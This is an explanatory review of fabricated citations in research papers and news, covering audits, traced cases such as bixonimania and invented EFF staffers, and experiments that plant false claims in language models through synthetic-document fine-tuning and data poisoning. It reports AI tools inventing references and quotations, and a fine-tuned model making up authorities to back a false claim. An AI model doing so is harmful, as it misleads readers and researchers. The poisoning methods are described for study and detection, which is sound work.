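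Software compared the details in each reference with the record under its identifier. Other software removed mismatches caused by faulty text extraction, and Claude 3.5 Haiku screened out harmless differences such as shortened titles. The researchers then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They classed a reference as fabricated only if none of the four listed it. If any did, they classed the identifier as wrong instead.

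The study found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. This rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Over the same period, the number of fabricated references rose from about 4 to 56.9 per 10,000 papers.

Three reviewers assessed 500 of the classified references without knowing how the system had classified them, and measured against their judgements its precision was 91 per cent. If that holds throughout, roughly 360 of the 4,046 references are not fabricated. The check did not measure how many fabrications the system missed.

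Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that 91 per cent of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. In the worst case that Topaz describes, 18 of the 30 references checked in a surgical paper were fabricated. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the analysis was "simplistic" because it did not separate references that support a paper's conclusions from incidental ones. That is a fair objection to using the count to measure harm, but it doesn't affect whether the cited works exist.

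Topaz told 林 that the rate was 16.7 per 10,000 for review articles and 10.6 for other papers. The interview describes these as numbers of references, but they make sense only as numbers of affected papers, because the overall rate was 16.4 fabricated references and 11.4 affected papers per 10,000. Reviews have longer bibliographies, so part of the gap would exist even if every reference were equally likely to be false.

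### Why the two rates are so far apart

Zhao and colleagues' rate is much higher even for the same kind of paper. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. Their papers had an average of about 39 checked references each, so the rate per reference was roughly

51.3/(10,000 × 39) ≈ 0.013%

Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central a few months earlier was 0.27 per cent, about 20 times as high.

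The counts differ mainly because Topaz and colleagues confirm individual cases, while Zhao and colleagues estimate the total. The *Lancet* count includes an invented reference only if its PubMed identifier belongs to another paper, it passes every filter and it appears in none of the four databases. In Zhao and colleagues' estimate, any reference without a matching title can contribute to the excess, whether or not it has an identifier.

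Requiring an identifier may exclude most invented references. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article suggests that publishers or PubMed Central, not authors, add many of these identifiers, sometimes by matching a reference to the wrong paper. If so, the audit mostly detects invented references that software has wrongly matched to real papers and misses those that resemble no indexed paper. Topaz and colleagues' figure is therefore closer to a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' figure covers more of the problem but is more sensitive to changes in what authors cite and what indexes contain.

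### Audits of conferences and universities

In smaller audits, people can check every suspicious reference. *GHOSTCITE* covers 56,381 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at eight conferences on artificial intelligence and computer security. Software flagged 2,530 of their 2.2 million references, and a team of 16 spent about a month looking for the cited works. The team judged 739 references invalid. They could not trace 603 of these, and the other 136 cited real works but got details seriously wrong.

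*HalluCitation Matters* examined 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. It considered only references that seemed to cite these conferences or arXiv, and stopped checking a paper after confirming one false reference. It found at least one false reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) notes that the organisers of ACL 2026 found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers during final checks.

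GPTZero, an AI detection company, scanned 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a major artificial intelligence conference. Its staff confirmed 100 false references in 53 papers. Ansari (2026) classified these references in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* and found that 66 were wholly invented and 27 mixed real and false details.

Utrecht University's Data School and the magazine *De Groene Amsterdammer* analysed 136,471 articles from every discipline by researchers at Dutch universities, as Veerbeek describes in *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles*. They confirmed 748 ghost references in 208 journal articles. Delta's *Number of ghost references in scientific articles growing rapidly* reports that one article in 1,400 contained ghost references in 2023, rising to one in 200 in 2026.

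| Audit | Papers examined | What counted as a false reference | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical articles | Identifier leads to another paper and four databases lack the title | 0.04% in 2023, 0.36% in early 2026 |
| Veerbeek | Articles from Dutch universities | No trace in a manual search, in an article with at least two suspects | 0.07% in 2023, 0.5% in 2026 |
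| Xu and colleagues | AI and security conferences | No trace in a manual search, or a real work with a seriously wrong title | 0.89% in 2020–2024, 1.61% in 2025 |
| Ansari | NeurIPS 2025 | Flagged by software and confirmed by GPTZero's staff | 1.1% |
| *HalluCitation Matters* | Language-processing conferences | No trace in a manual search, or at least two key details wrong | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
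| *Testing Our Foundations* | A computing education symposium | No trace in repeated searches, and some details verifiably false | 2.3% in 2026 |

Every audit in the table with figures for more than one period found an increase, despite the different methods. The rates themselves are much harder to compare between audits. They are higher for computing conference papers than for biomedical articles, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding of higher rates in computer science, but the audits also use different definitions.

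Some audits miss errors that others are designed to catch. The Dutch team accepted any reference whose DOI existed, even if the DOI belonged to a different paper. Topaz and colleagues designed their system to detect such mismatches, and Ansari found that at least 29 of the 100 NeurIPS references had a link or identifier leading to an unrelated work. The Dutch team also ignored articles with only one suspicious reference. Most affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had one or two fabrications, so the Dutch figures probably leave out many articles with fabricated references.

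Counts that skip manual checking can be far too high. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, reports that 17.0 per cent of 5,514 references in 50 survey papers on artificial intelligence were "phantoms". But İlter attributes 78.5 per cent of these phantoms to text garbled during extraction from PDF files, which prevented software from finding real papers. Another 16.4 per cent had identifiers that did not work, including some that the extraction had cut short. Only 48 references, or 0.9 per cent of the total, had no recognisable match, and these may include real works missing from the two databases searched. İlter found no increase between September 2024 and January 2026, but this is weak evidence about invention because most of the phantoms were extraction errors.

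When people checked the suspicious references, most turned out to be legitimate. The Dutch team confirmed fewer than one in ten of those they examined by hand as invented, and Xu and colleagues confirmed 29 per cent. Many of the Dutch team's false alarms were translated titles, unindexed conference papers or articles described as forthcoming. In *Testing Our Foundations*, reviewers examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. Of these, 229 were correct in print, but the publisher's database had altered them.

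### What the counts can show about causes

The timing of the increase suggests that language models are responsible for much of it. Zhao and colleagues also estimated AI use from the wording of arXiv abstracts and found that fields with more signs of AI use had more invented references (a correlation of 0.441). The same pattern held for individual papers. This is good evidence that AI use and invented references are linked, but an author may use a chatbot to improve an abstract without asking it for references.

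In all four of Zhao and colleagues' collections, the steepest rise began in 2024, well over a year after ChatGPT's release. They suggest that authors began using AI search tools and research assistants that produce citations automatically. Topaz told 林 that biomedical papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so the effects of AI use appeared late. Publication delays can't fully explain the timing, because preprints appear soon after submission and their rates followed a similar course.

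Other causes also contribute. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in 0.76 to 0.98 per cent of papers every year from 2020 to 2024. One paper from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, cites a conference paper called "Heimdallr" that does not appear in the proceedings. Topaz and colleagues also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated research papers. Topaz told 林 about two names that recurred as authors on 11 papers in one journal in a single year. Those papers covered several unrelated fields and contained 15 fabricated references.

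*HalluCitation Matters* advises against treating a reference to a nonexistent paper as proof of AI use, because faulty database records also produce such references. One incorrect arXiv identifier in a database has spread to hundreds of later citations.

Authors' accounts are the most direct evidence of how particular invented references arose. Delta reports that several academics had asked a chatbot an innocent question, such as whether they had overlooked an important source. A postdoctoral researcher in Delft had used AI to find literature supporting certain claims and had not checked the results. The resulting article contained 15 nonexistent references, and its authors asked the journal to retract it. These accounts come only from people willing to explain themselves, so they can't show what share of invented references began this way.

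### What the counts can show about repetition

A rising total of invented references could come from new inventions or from copies of old ones. The total is 100 whether 100 papers each contain a different invented reference or all contain the same one. Simkin and Roychowdhury could estimate copying because they counted distinct misprints as well as misprinted citations. Audits of invented references would likewise need to count distinct references as well as total appearances.

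Xu and colleagues list ten false titles that recurred in different papers. The most common appeared in 16 papers, and together the ten account for 48 references. If the total of 739 invalid references counts every appearance, 38 of the 739 (5 per cent) repeated an earlier one. Among misprinted citations to Kosterlitz and Thouless, 77 per cent repeated an earlier misprint. The comparison is rough, because the misprint study followed one famous paper and Xu and colleagues would have missed copies outside their eight conferences. Even so, it suggests that most of the false references in their sample were not copies of one another.

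Topaz and colleagues' audit offers less evidence on this point. The University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works, said when announcing the audit that other articles have already cited some of the fabricated references. In the interview with 林, however, Topaz describes other papers citing the articles that contain those references. An author can cite such an article for its own findings without repeating a fabricated reference.

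When the same false reference appears in more than one paper, someone has to trace it before anyone can explain the repetition. One of the invented references at NeurIPS had already appeared in another group's preprint. Ansari suggests that a model learned it during training, but the author could also have copied it from the preprint, or a search tool could have retrieved it. The title that recurred in 16 papers was a wrong version of the title of AugMix, a real paper on image recognition. Xu and colleagues found that the citation button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, produced the same wrong title, so authors could have taken it from there independently. In another case, however, the researchers traced a faulty reference from one paper to later papers that had copied it.

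## False attributions followed from one text to the next

An investigator can trace how a false attribution spread by dating each appearance and working out whether somebody copied it, a search tool retrieved it, or a model learned it in training or invented it afresh. Investigators have traced a nonexistent article, a made-up disease, a meaningless laboratory term and a series of nonexistent experts.

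### An article that exists in several versions

In December 2025, Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, noticed that a manuscript submitted to a journal he helps edit cited an article under his name called "Education governance and datafication". He often writes about these topics but had never written the article. *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Pam, 2026) reproduces part of his blog post about what happened next. A Google search turned up the same title with different details.

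| | In the manuscript | Found through Google |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Williamson | Williamson and Piattoeva |
| Year | 2021 | 2022 |
| Journal | *European Educational Research Journal* | *Education and Information Technologies* |
| Volume and pages | 20(3), 279–296 | 27, 3515–3531 |

Williamson has published in the first journal. He has also written with Nelli Piattoeva, but not for the second.

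Google Scholar also listed the nonexistent article, with 43 citations by the time Tay wrote about it. The free version of ChatGPT told Tay the article was real, on the grounds that another journal's web page cited it. Williamson and Piattoeva published real work on related topics in 2019 and 2020, so a person could have garbled one of those titles, or a model could have learned to associate both names with the subject.

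The phantom's origin is unclear. Some of the citing papers are dated before ChatGPT's release, but one published in 2019 could not have cited an article dated 2021 or 2022. Either that paper's date is wrong, which Tay thinks is possible, or it cites another version of the phantom, or Google Scholar attached a different reference to the entry.

Tay thinks the 43 citations probably arose in several ways. People may have found the Google Scholar entry or copied the reference from an earlier paper, and chatbots may have found it on web pages. Models may also have invented similar references, which Google Scholar then counted as citations of the same article. Library software can make a phantom reference more convincing, because some publishing platforms add a library link to each reference, and the link for a phantom can open what looks like a real catalogue record with an option to request a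 copy.

No publisher can retract an article it never published, so each citing paper needs its own correction. Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) describes a growing number of citing papers. In March 2026 Williamson spoke to *The Observer* about how the article had acquired a "life of its own", according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026).

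### Copying or separate invention?

A later study examined 137 papers connected with the phantom and found exact duplication in nearly 30 per cent of cases. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises the study's conclusion that the false references combine real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways.

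Copying usually preserves arbitrary details, as it did with the misprinted page numbers in physics papers, so a reference with unique details is unlikely to be a complete copy. But a person or a chatbot could have taken the title from an existing page and made up the rest. It therefore doesn't follow that people copied 30 per cent of the references and models invented the other 70.

Exact duplicates can also arise without copying. Suppose 137 authors each get a reference from a model that chooses at random among K equally likely versions. The expected share of papers whose version matches at least one other is

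1 − (1 − 1/K)^136

The share is 30 per cent with 380 possible versions and about 3 per cent with 5,000. Real models produce some versions more often than others, which generally makes matches more common. Without knowing how much more often, one can't tell whether the duplicates reflect a lot of copying or none.

The sizes of the groups would be more informative. In the example with 380 versions, most of the matches would be pairs. If 20 papers gave the same journal, volume and pages, either people had copied that version or models strongly favoured it. To help distinguish these explanations, an investigator could ask models for references on the topic many times, without search, and count how often they produced that version.

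The study also checked the references in ten AI-generated essays on datafication and school governance. Most were real or partly accurate, but 9.2 per cent were invented, and one of these exactly matched the most common version of the phantom. An AI system can therefore give the phantom to a new user. The system may not have invented it afresh, because a system with web access could have found it in a paper that cites it.

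The study also asked ChatGPT how it generates citations and concluded that it builds plausible references from learned patterns without checking them. That is probably right, but a model's description of its own workings is weak evidence, because the model could have learned the explanation from text about chatbots.

### A disease planted on the web

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how text from the web ends up in chatbots' answers. In 2024 she and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. Because they planted the name themselves, its origin is known, unlike the origin of Williamson's phantom.

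The team published two blog posts and two preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The first post appeared on March 16, 2024, and the preprints on April 26 and May 6. In April, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light. These answers can't have come from the second preprint, which was not yet online.

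Some of the questions named the disease, while others only described symptoms. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen.

The preprints contained obvious jokes. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", his university does not exist, and the acknowledgements include thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. At least one of the papers includes a statement that it is entirely made up. But the abstract of the second preprint, *Bixonimania* by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), reads much like an ordinary clinical trial abstract, with 50 participants and a control group. It does contain an easily missed clue, since the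 "blue" light has a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red.

Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) cited this preprint in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, published in the medical journal *Cureus* on November 27, 2024. They had studied 250 people with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark skin around the eyes. People with more severe POM spent more time at screens, which fitted the made-up disease. They wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure".

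According to the abstract of *Bixonimania*, researchers had only hypothesised such a link. The article left out this qualification, a change Greenberg calls citation transmutation. The preprint existed and described the disease, so the reference is not a phantom. But the researchers it names don't exist, and the article presents a confessed fabrication as evidence.

Smithsonian magazine infers that scientists who cited the preprints had not read them. They may have relied on an abstract or a chatbot's answer, but the *Cureus* article alone can't show which.

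Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation in a peer-reviewed journal made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. This is plausible if search tools rank journals above blogs, but she gave Feltman no before-and-after measurements.

*Cureus* retracted the article on March 30, 2026, 16 months after publishing it. On April 10 the preprint server withdrew Izgubljenovic and colleagues' paper, which had been online for almost two years. Several AI systems changed their answers after the experiment became news.

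### A term from two separate mistakes

"Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory method but means nothing. Although it is a term rather than an attribution, it is useful for tracing because few people would write it by chance.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" seems to have arisen twice. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace it first to two papers from the 1950s in *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software that digitised the printed pages read straight across two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron microscopy" in the other. The phrase appeared again in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently because of a translation error. Scanning electron microscopy is a real method, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

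Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* describes how a Russian chemist pointed out the phrase in November 2022, in a paper Springer Nature had published that year. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, found it in several other papers, most by authors from Iran. He suggested that a language model had learned it from a badly scanned article and reproduced it in text that other papers then plagiarised.

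Snoswell and colleagues tested part of this idea by having several models continue snippets of the 1950s papers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently completed them with the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The 17 most likely completions from GPT-3.5, a later version, all contained the phrase. The researchers also found it in the output of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

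They consider the web archive Common Crawl the most likely source. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* explains that they could make this connection because OpenAI had disclosed that it used Common Crawl to train GPT-3.

The test supports only the first half of Magazinov's theory, although Freethink describes the theory as seemingly proven. A model that continues an old article with words from a bad scan has probably learned that text or something very close to it. The test does not show that the model would use the phrase when helping someone write a new paper about, say, cellulose.

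It also doesn't show where the newer papers got the phrase. GPT-3 can't be the source of the phrase in the papers from 2017 and 2019. Later authors could have made the same translation error or copied from those papers. The 2022 paper matched a Farsi advertisement offering places on its author list, which suggests that a paper mill was involved. The mill could have used a language model or reused text from earlier papers.

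Publishers have corrected the phrase unevenly. Springer Nature retracted the 2022 paper in 2024 for several reasons, including "nonstandard phrases". MDPI changed "vegetative" to "scanning" in one of its articles. Elsevier initially defended the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although its paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. It later issued a correction. Google Scholar still listed 22 papers with the phrase in April 2025.

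Snoswell and colleagues note that the phrase is hard to remove from training data. A filter that deletes every page containing it would also delete the articles that explain the error.

### A new expert in each article

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, has found invented quotations attributed to its staff on several news sites. In September 2025, EFF reported that the technology site WinBuzzer had published a false quotation attributed to EFF's Corynne McSherry on June 26, with a link to an article that does not exist. The journalist who wrote the story used the quotation again in stories on July 27 and August 27.

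The journalist, who is also the site's founder and editor-in-chief, apologised and said he used AI tools for research and citations. He said the tools seemed to make up quotations from EFF but did not usually do so with other sources. One possible reason is that technology reporters quote EFF so often that a model learns to produce EFF quotations in articles about privacy or copyright.

On June 18, 2025, another site, the Arabian Post, quoted "Linh Nguyen from the Electronic Frontier Foundation". Nobody at EFF remembers anyone by that name working there. The Arabian Post removed the article after EFF complained, but other sites did not reply to EFF. One false quotation disappeared from the site that published it, but a copy remained in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old web pages.

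A year later, EFF found five more nonexistent employees on a single site, News-USA Today, within two months. After EFF contacted the site, it published a sixth, an "Executive Director" named Jared Cohen, on June 9, 2026. *‘News’ Site Keeps Hallucinating EFF Staffers* (Richman, 2026) links to articles in which the site used these invented experts on subjects as remote from EFF's work as a missing person in Japan and a 3D model of a fictional character. EFF suspects that the site uses AI but has not confirmed it.

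The six names are all different, so the articles did not simply copy an expert from one another. If a model wrote them, it probably reused a formula in which an expert from a well-known organisation comments on the news, filling in a new name each time. Removing one false name from the web or from training data would do little to stop this. The McSherry quotation is different because the same words appeared three times under the same journalist's name.

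Texts can share a mistake without one having copied it from another. CJR's *When the Pink-Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* (2025) describes several websites that attributed invented remarks to "Dr. Emily Bell", the director of Columbia University's Tow Center. Bell is a professor but does not have a doctorate. The sites could have copied the "Dr.", but many professors have doctorates, so separate models could easily make the same guess.

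### Which steps were copying, retrieval or retraining?

| Step | Most likely explanation | Reason or remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT accepts Williamson's phantom as real | Retrieval | It pointed to a web page that cited the phantom |
| Papers cite the phantom with identical details | Copying or separate invention | Nobody knows how strongly models favour each version |
| Papers cite the phantom with different details | Invention | Some may have inherited the title |
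| Chatbots describe bixonimania | Retrieval | They did so within weeks of the first post |
| *Cureus* article cites the preprint | Human copying | The authors may have used a chatbot |
| Iranian papers use the nonsense phrase | Separate translation errors | The second may have copied the first |
| GPT-3 completes the nonsense phrase | Training on earlier text | Its full training data are secret |
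| Papers from the 2020s use the phrase | Unclear | Translation, plagiarism and AI could all explain it |
| WinBuzzer repeats the McSherry quotation | Human copying | The journalist also used AI tools |
| News-USA Today quotes six EFF employees | Separate inventions | Nobody has confirmed that a model wrote the articles |

The bixonimania answers appeared at most six and a half weeks after the first blog post. That was probably too soon for retraining, so the timing is good evidence of retrieval. Even in 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 came out at least two months after its training data ended. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around Common Crawl and training, but she also told Feltman that chatbots take in current information from the internet.

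A long delay is weaker evidence of training. A chatbot can search for a two-year-old page as easily as a new one, so answers from 2026 could still have come from search.

### How to test for transmission through weights

To show that a false attribution passed through a model's weights, researchers would need to ask about it without search or documents in the input. They would ask the same questions of models whose training data end before the attribution first appeared and models whose data end after it. If only the later models give the attribution, they may have learned it in training, but any earlier model that gives it must have generated it independently.

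Newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, so the test also needs a comparison. Researchers could write similar false references that nobody has published and measure how often each model produces them by chance. The effect of publication would then be

(P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

Here P₁ and P₂ are the rates at which the earlier and later models produce the published false reference, and C₁ and C₂ are their average rates for the unpublished ones. Suppose the rate for the published reference rises from 1 to 7 per cent and the average for the unpublished ones rises from 1 to 3 per cent. Of the 6 percentage point rise for the published reference, 4 points are the effect and 2 reflect a general change in what the models write.

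The questions must not give away the answer. A model asked "What is bixonimania?" may make up a definition because the question implies that the disease exists. If the model supplied the name after reading only a list of symptoms, that would be stronger evidence that it had learned the name. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because the company might have filtered out the relevant pages, or the model might have learned the name but not recalled it for that question.

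None of the four cases fully meets this test. "Vegetative electron microscopy" comes closest, because the researchers compared models and GPT-3 answered without search. But the phrase was already in print before OpenAI released GPT-2 or GPT-3, so the researchers did not compare models from before and after it appeared. GPT-3 is also much larger than the two earlier models and may memorise more. The result is good evidence that a scanning error entered a model's weights, but it doesn't show that a false attribution did.

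Williamson's phantom is a poor candidate for tracing from one text to the next because its first appearance has no reliable date, and models can apparently produce the title by combining familiar names and topics. The EFF names are also poor candidates because nobody has shown that any of them passed from one article to another.

Bixonimania is the best candidate for a proper test because the name is unusual and the date of its first appearance is known. A model whose training data end before March 2024 could not have learned it. Claude Fable 5, whose data end in January 2026, could have learned about the disease from the preprints or the *Cureus* article, but not from the retraction or the news coverage that followed. Fable 5.1, whose data end in June 2026, could have learned that the disease was a hoax. If Fable 5.1 could explain the hoax without search, it would have learned both the name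 and the correction in training.

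## Experiments that train models on false or machine-written text

Researchers can write a false claim, train a model on it, and compare the model's answers before and after training. This way, they don't have to wait for a hoax such as bixonimania to reach a commercial model.

### Planting a false claim

In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, one model writes thousands of documents, such as news stories and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as true, and researchers fine-tune a second model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to plant 24 false claims, normally one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a publicly available model. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

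| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| An earlier event that the training data contradict | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| A subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| An egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

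Slocum and colleagues say a model believes a claim if it treats the claim like something it learned in pretraining. They first tested whether the model used the claim in other tasks. For example, a model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They then challenged the claim by telling the model that it had just learned something false, asking it to find the errors in a text that stated the claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they used probes to compare the model's hidden states for planted claims and true statements.

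The model generally used the more plausible claims in other tasks and defended them when challenged, sometimes citing details from the false documents. Longer reasoning made little difference. When a claim was in the prompt instead, the model used it but often dropped it when challenged. Planted claims persisted at least as strongly in larger models as in smaller ones.

The model treated egregious claims as true only in some contexts. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but recognised the law as false when asked to criticise a text about it. In a stricter test on a model with 8 billion weights, a probe trained to separate planted falsehoods from true statements identified most of the falsehoods. It missed all the false claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

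### Planted sources and ignored warnings

One planted claim was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that fit the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers falsely credited the discovery to 2018 research by a Dr. Elena Marconi, with support from an "Oxford Financial Mathematics Institute". When they later asked the trained model to improve a trading program, they mentioned neither name, but the model based its answer on Marconi's 2018 research and later studies by the institute.

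That answer shows a model repeating a false attribution it learned in training, which none of the traced cases could establish. It is a single printed example from a model trained on thousands of documents, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to name well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the claims took hold about equally well in each case. They had thought the sources' reputation might matter because earlier research suggested that models can learn to trust reliable-looking sources.

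They also trained the model on claims and warnings together, which is necessary to test for the sleeper effect in a model. Every document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version of the warning identified the false parts. Both versions reduced the model's belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the others, even though the model described the documents as untrustworthy when asked directly.

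This resembles the sleeper effect, but nobody showed that the model discounted the claims at first and stopped later. The result suggests that the admission in the bixonimania papers would offer little protection if a company trained a model on them. Training on chats with an instruction to pretend that the claim was true worked better, because the model no longer stated the claim once the researchers removed the instruction.

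Training a model on one false claim can also affect how it handles unrelated names. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional. Models fine-tuned on a single false claim became worse at telling the two apart. A model trained on thousands of claims, each stated in the prompt before its document, kept most of this ability. But when given a new false claim in the prompt, it sometimes made up authorities to support the claim and dismissed the truth as outdated.

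### How much false text it takes

Models typically began to absorb planted claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. But the Van der Geer reference, one of the most widely copied phantom references, has only a little over 500 citations. Fine-tuning also concentrates false text far more than pretraining does. These differences may help explain why the models that Topaz and colleagues tested rarely repeated published fabrications.

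A much smaller share of false text can still do damage if it covers a whole subject. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, describes an experiment with The Pile, a popular collection of training text. Replacing 0.001 per cent of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models trained on the text more likely to repeat medical errors. According to Carew, who summarised the study for the medical site JournalFeed, inaccurate responses became about 5 per cent more likely. These models did about as well on standard medical benchmarks as models trained on the unaltered text, so the benchmarks did not reveal the damage.

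Even 0.001 per cent of a training set is a lot of text compared with one false reference. A 40-token reference that appears 500 times adds up to 20,000 tokens. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, that is 0.0000002 per cent, or one five-thousandth of the share in the medical experiment. However, the share may not be the best measure. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, cites research in which the number of documents needed to poison a model was nearly constant.

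Krestnikov's own experiments suggest that consistency matters too. Small models learned from mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The researcher then measured how much probability the correct solution received:

share = P(correct)/(P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution))

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50 per cent. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights scored 59.0 per cent, while smaller models showed no preference for the truth. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the 86-million-weight model scored 48.8 per cent, and models of all four sizes showed no preference for the correct solution. However, a different kind of consistent rule produced a slight preference for the truth, at 55.6 per cent.

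If references behave similarly, a phantom reference copied with identical details would be harder for a model to discount than one that appears in many versions. Results from mathematics problems alone can't establish this, but the possibility is another reason to count exact duplicates in audits.

### When the story outlasts the number

A model can lose the exact wording of a falsehood but retain its meaning. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, studied Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

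The researchers trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, then asked the copies for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Copies trained on the misleading posts said in 15 of 36 answers that people had been arrested for arson, compared with three answers after the corrected posts and one after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183, so a search for that number would have missed more than half of the false answers. Others gave numbers such as 13 or 133.

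In a further experiment, Tian and Rizoiu changed the number and the wording separately. Texts that gave the correct number, 24, but described the charges as "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58.3 per cent of responses. Texts with the wrong number and the correct legal wording led to no such claims. Similarly, an investigator who looks only for exact copies of a misattribution could miss cases where a model has learned the false link between a claim and a source but words it differently.

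Correcting a model may also leave damage that some tests miss. Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capitals, such as Berlin for France, then trained them on the true ones. In the version where false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4 per cent of direct comparisons. But in a game that used their yes-or-no answers to pick the capital from eight cards, they succeeded only 10.8 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Models that received the same correction without the false training succeeded 88.4 per cent of the time.

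The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, and the success rate after correction was 82.7 per cent. This is closer to conditions on the web, where a false attribution usually appears alongside accurate text. The clearest results come from one model and three training runs, so they show that damage can go undetected when a model is questioned directly, but not how often this happens.

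### Training on a model's own output

Machine-written text can also degrade a model even if nobody planted an error in it. Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem, called model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a model on human text, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. *Context Collapse* (2026), a review of later research, summarises their finding that rare events disappeared and the models' behaviour narrowed.

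Rare items vanish first even if every model reproduces frequencies as accurately as possible. Suppose that a body of text contains N items and the model generates another N. If an item makes up a share p of the old text, the chance that the new text leaves it out is

(1 − p)^N

An item that appeared once in 10,000 has p = 1/10,000, so its chance of disappearing is about 37 per cent. For one that appeared ten times, the chance is only 0.005 per cent. Once an item is gone, the next model can't learn it from the text. The table shows how the losses add up if each generation trains only on the previous one's output. Its values are calculated, not measured.

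| Appearances in the original text | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 5 generations | Lost after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |

In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) tested this explanation with simple models that predict each word mainly from the two before it. The first model learned from Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and 12 further generations followed. Le measured how many of the original text's rare words remained in the training text and how much *perplexity* rose. Higher perplexity means the model predicts human text less accurately.

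| Training text for each generation | Rare words remaining | Perplexity compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Model output only | 20% | 7.7 times |
| 10% new human text | 49% | 2.8 times |
| 30% new human text | 75% | 1.6 times |
| 50% new human text | 86% | 1.3 times |
| All earlier text kept | 100% | 1.3 times |

A calculation that assumed rare words were lost only by chance predicted the share remaining in every generation to within three percentage points. Explaining the loss therefore doesn't require the models to have a special tendency to forget rare words.

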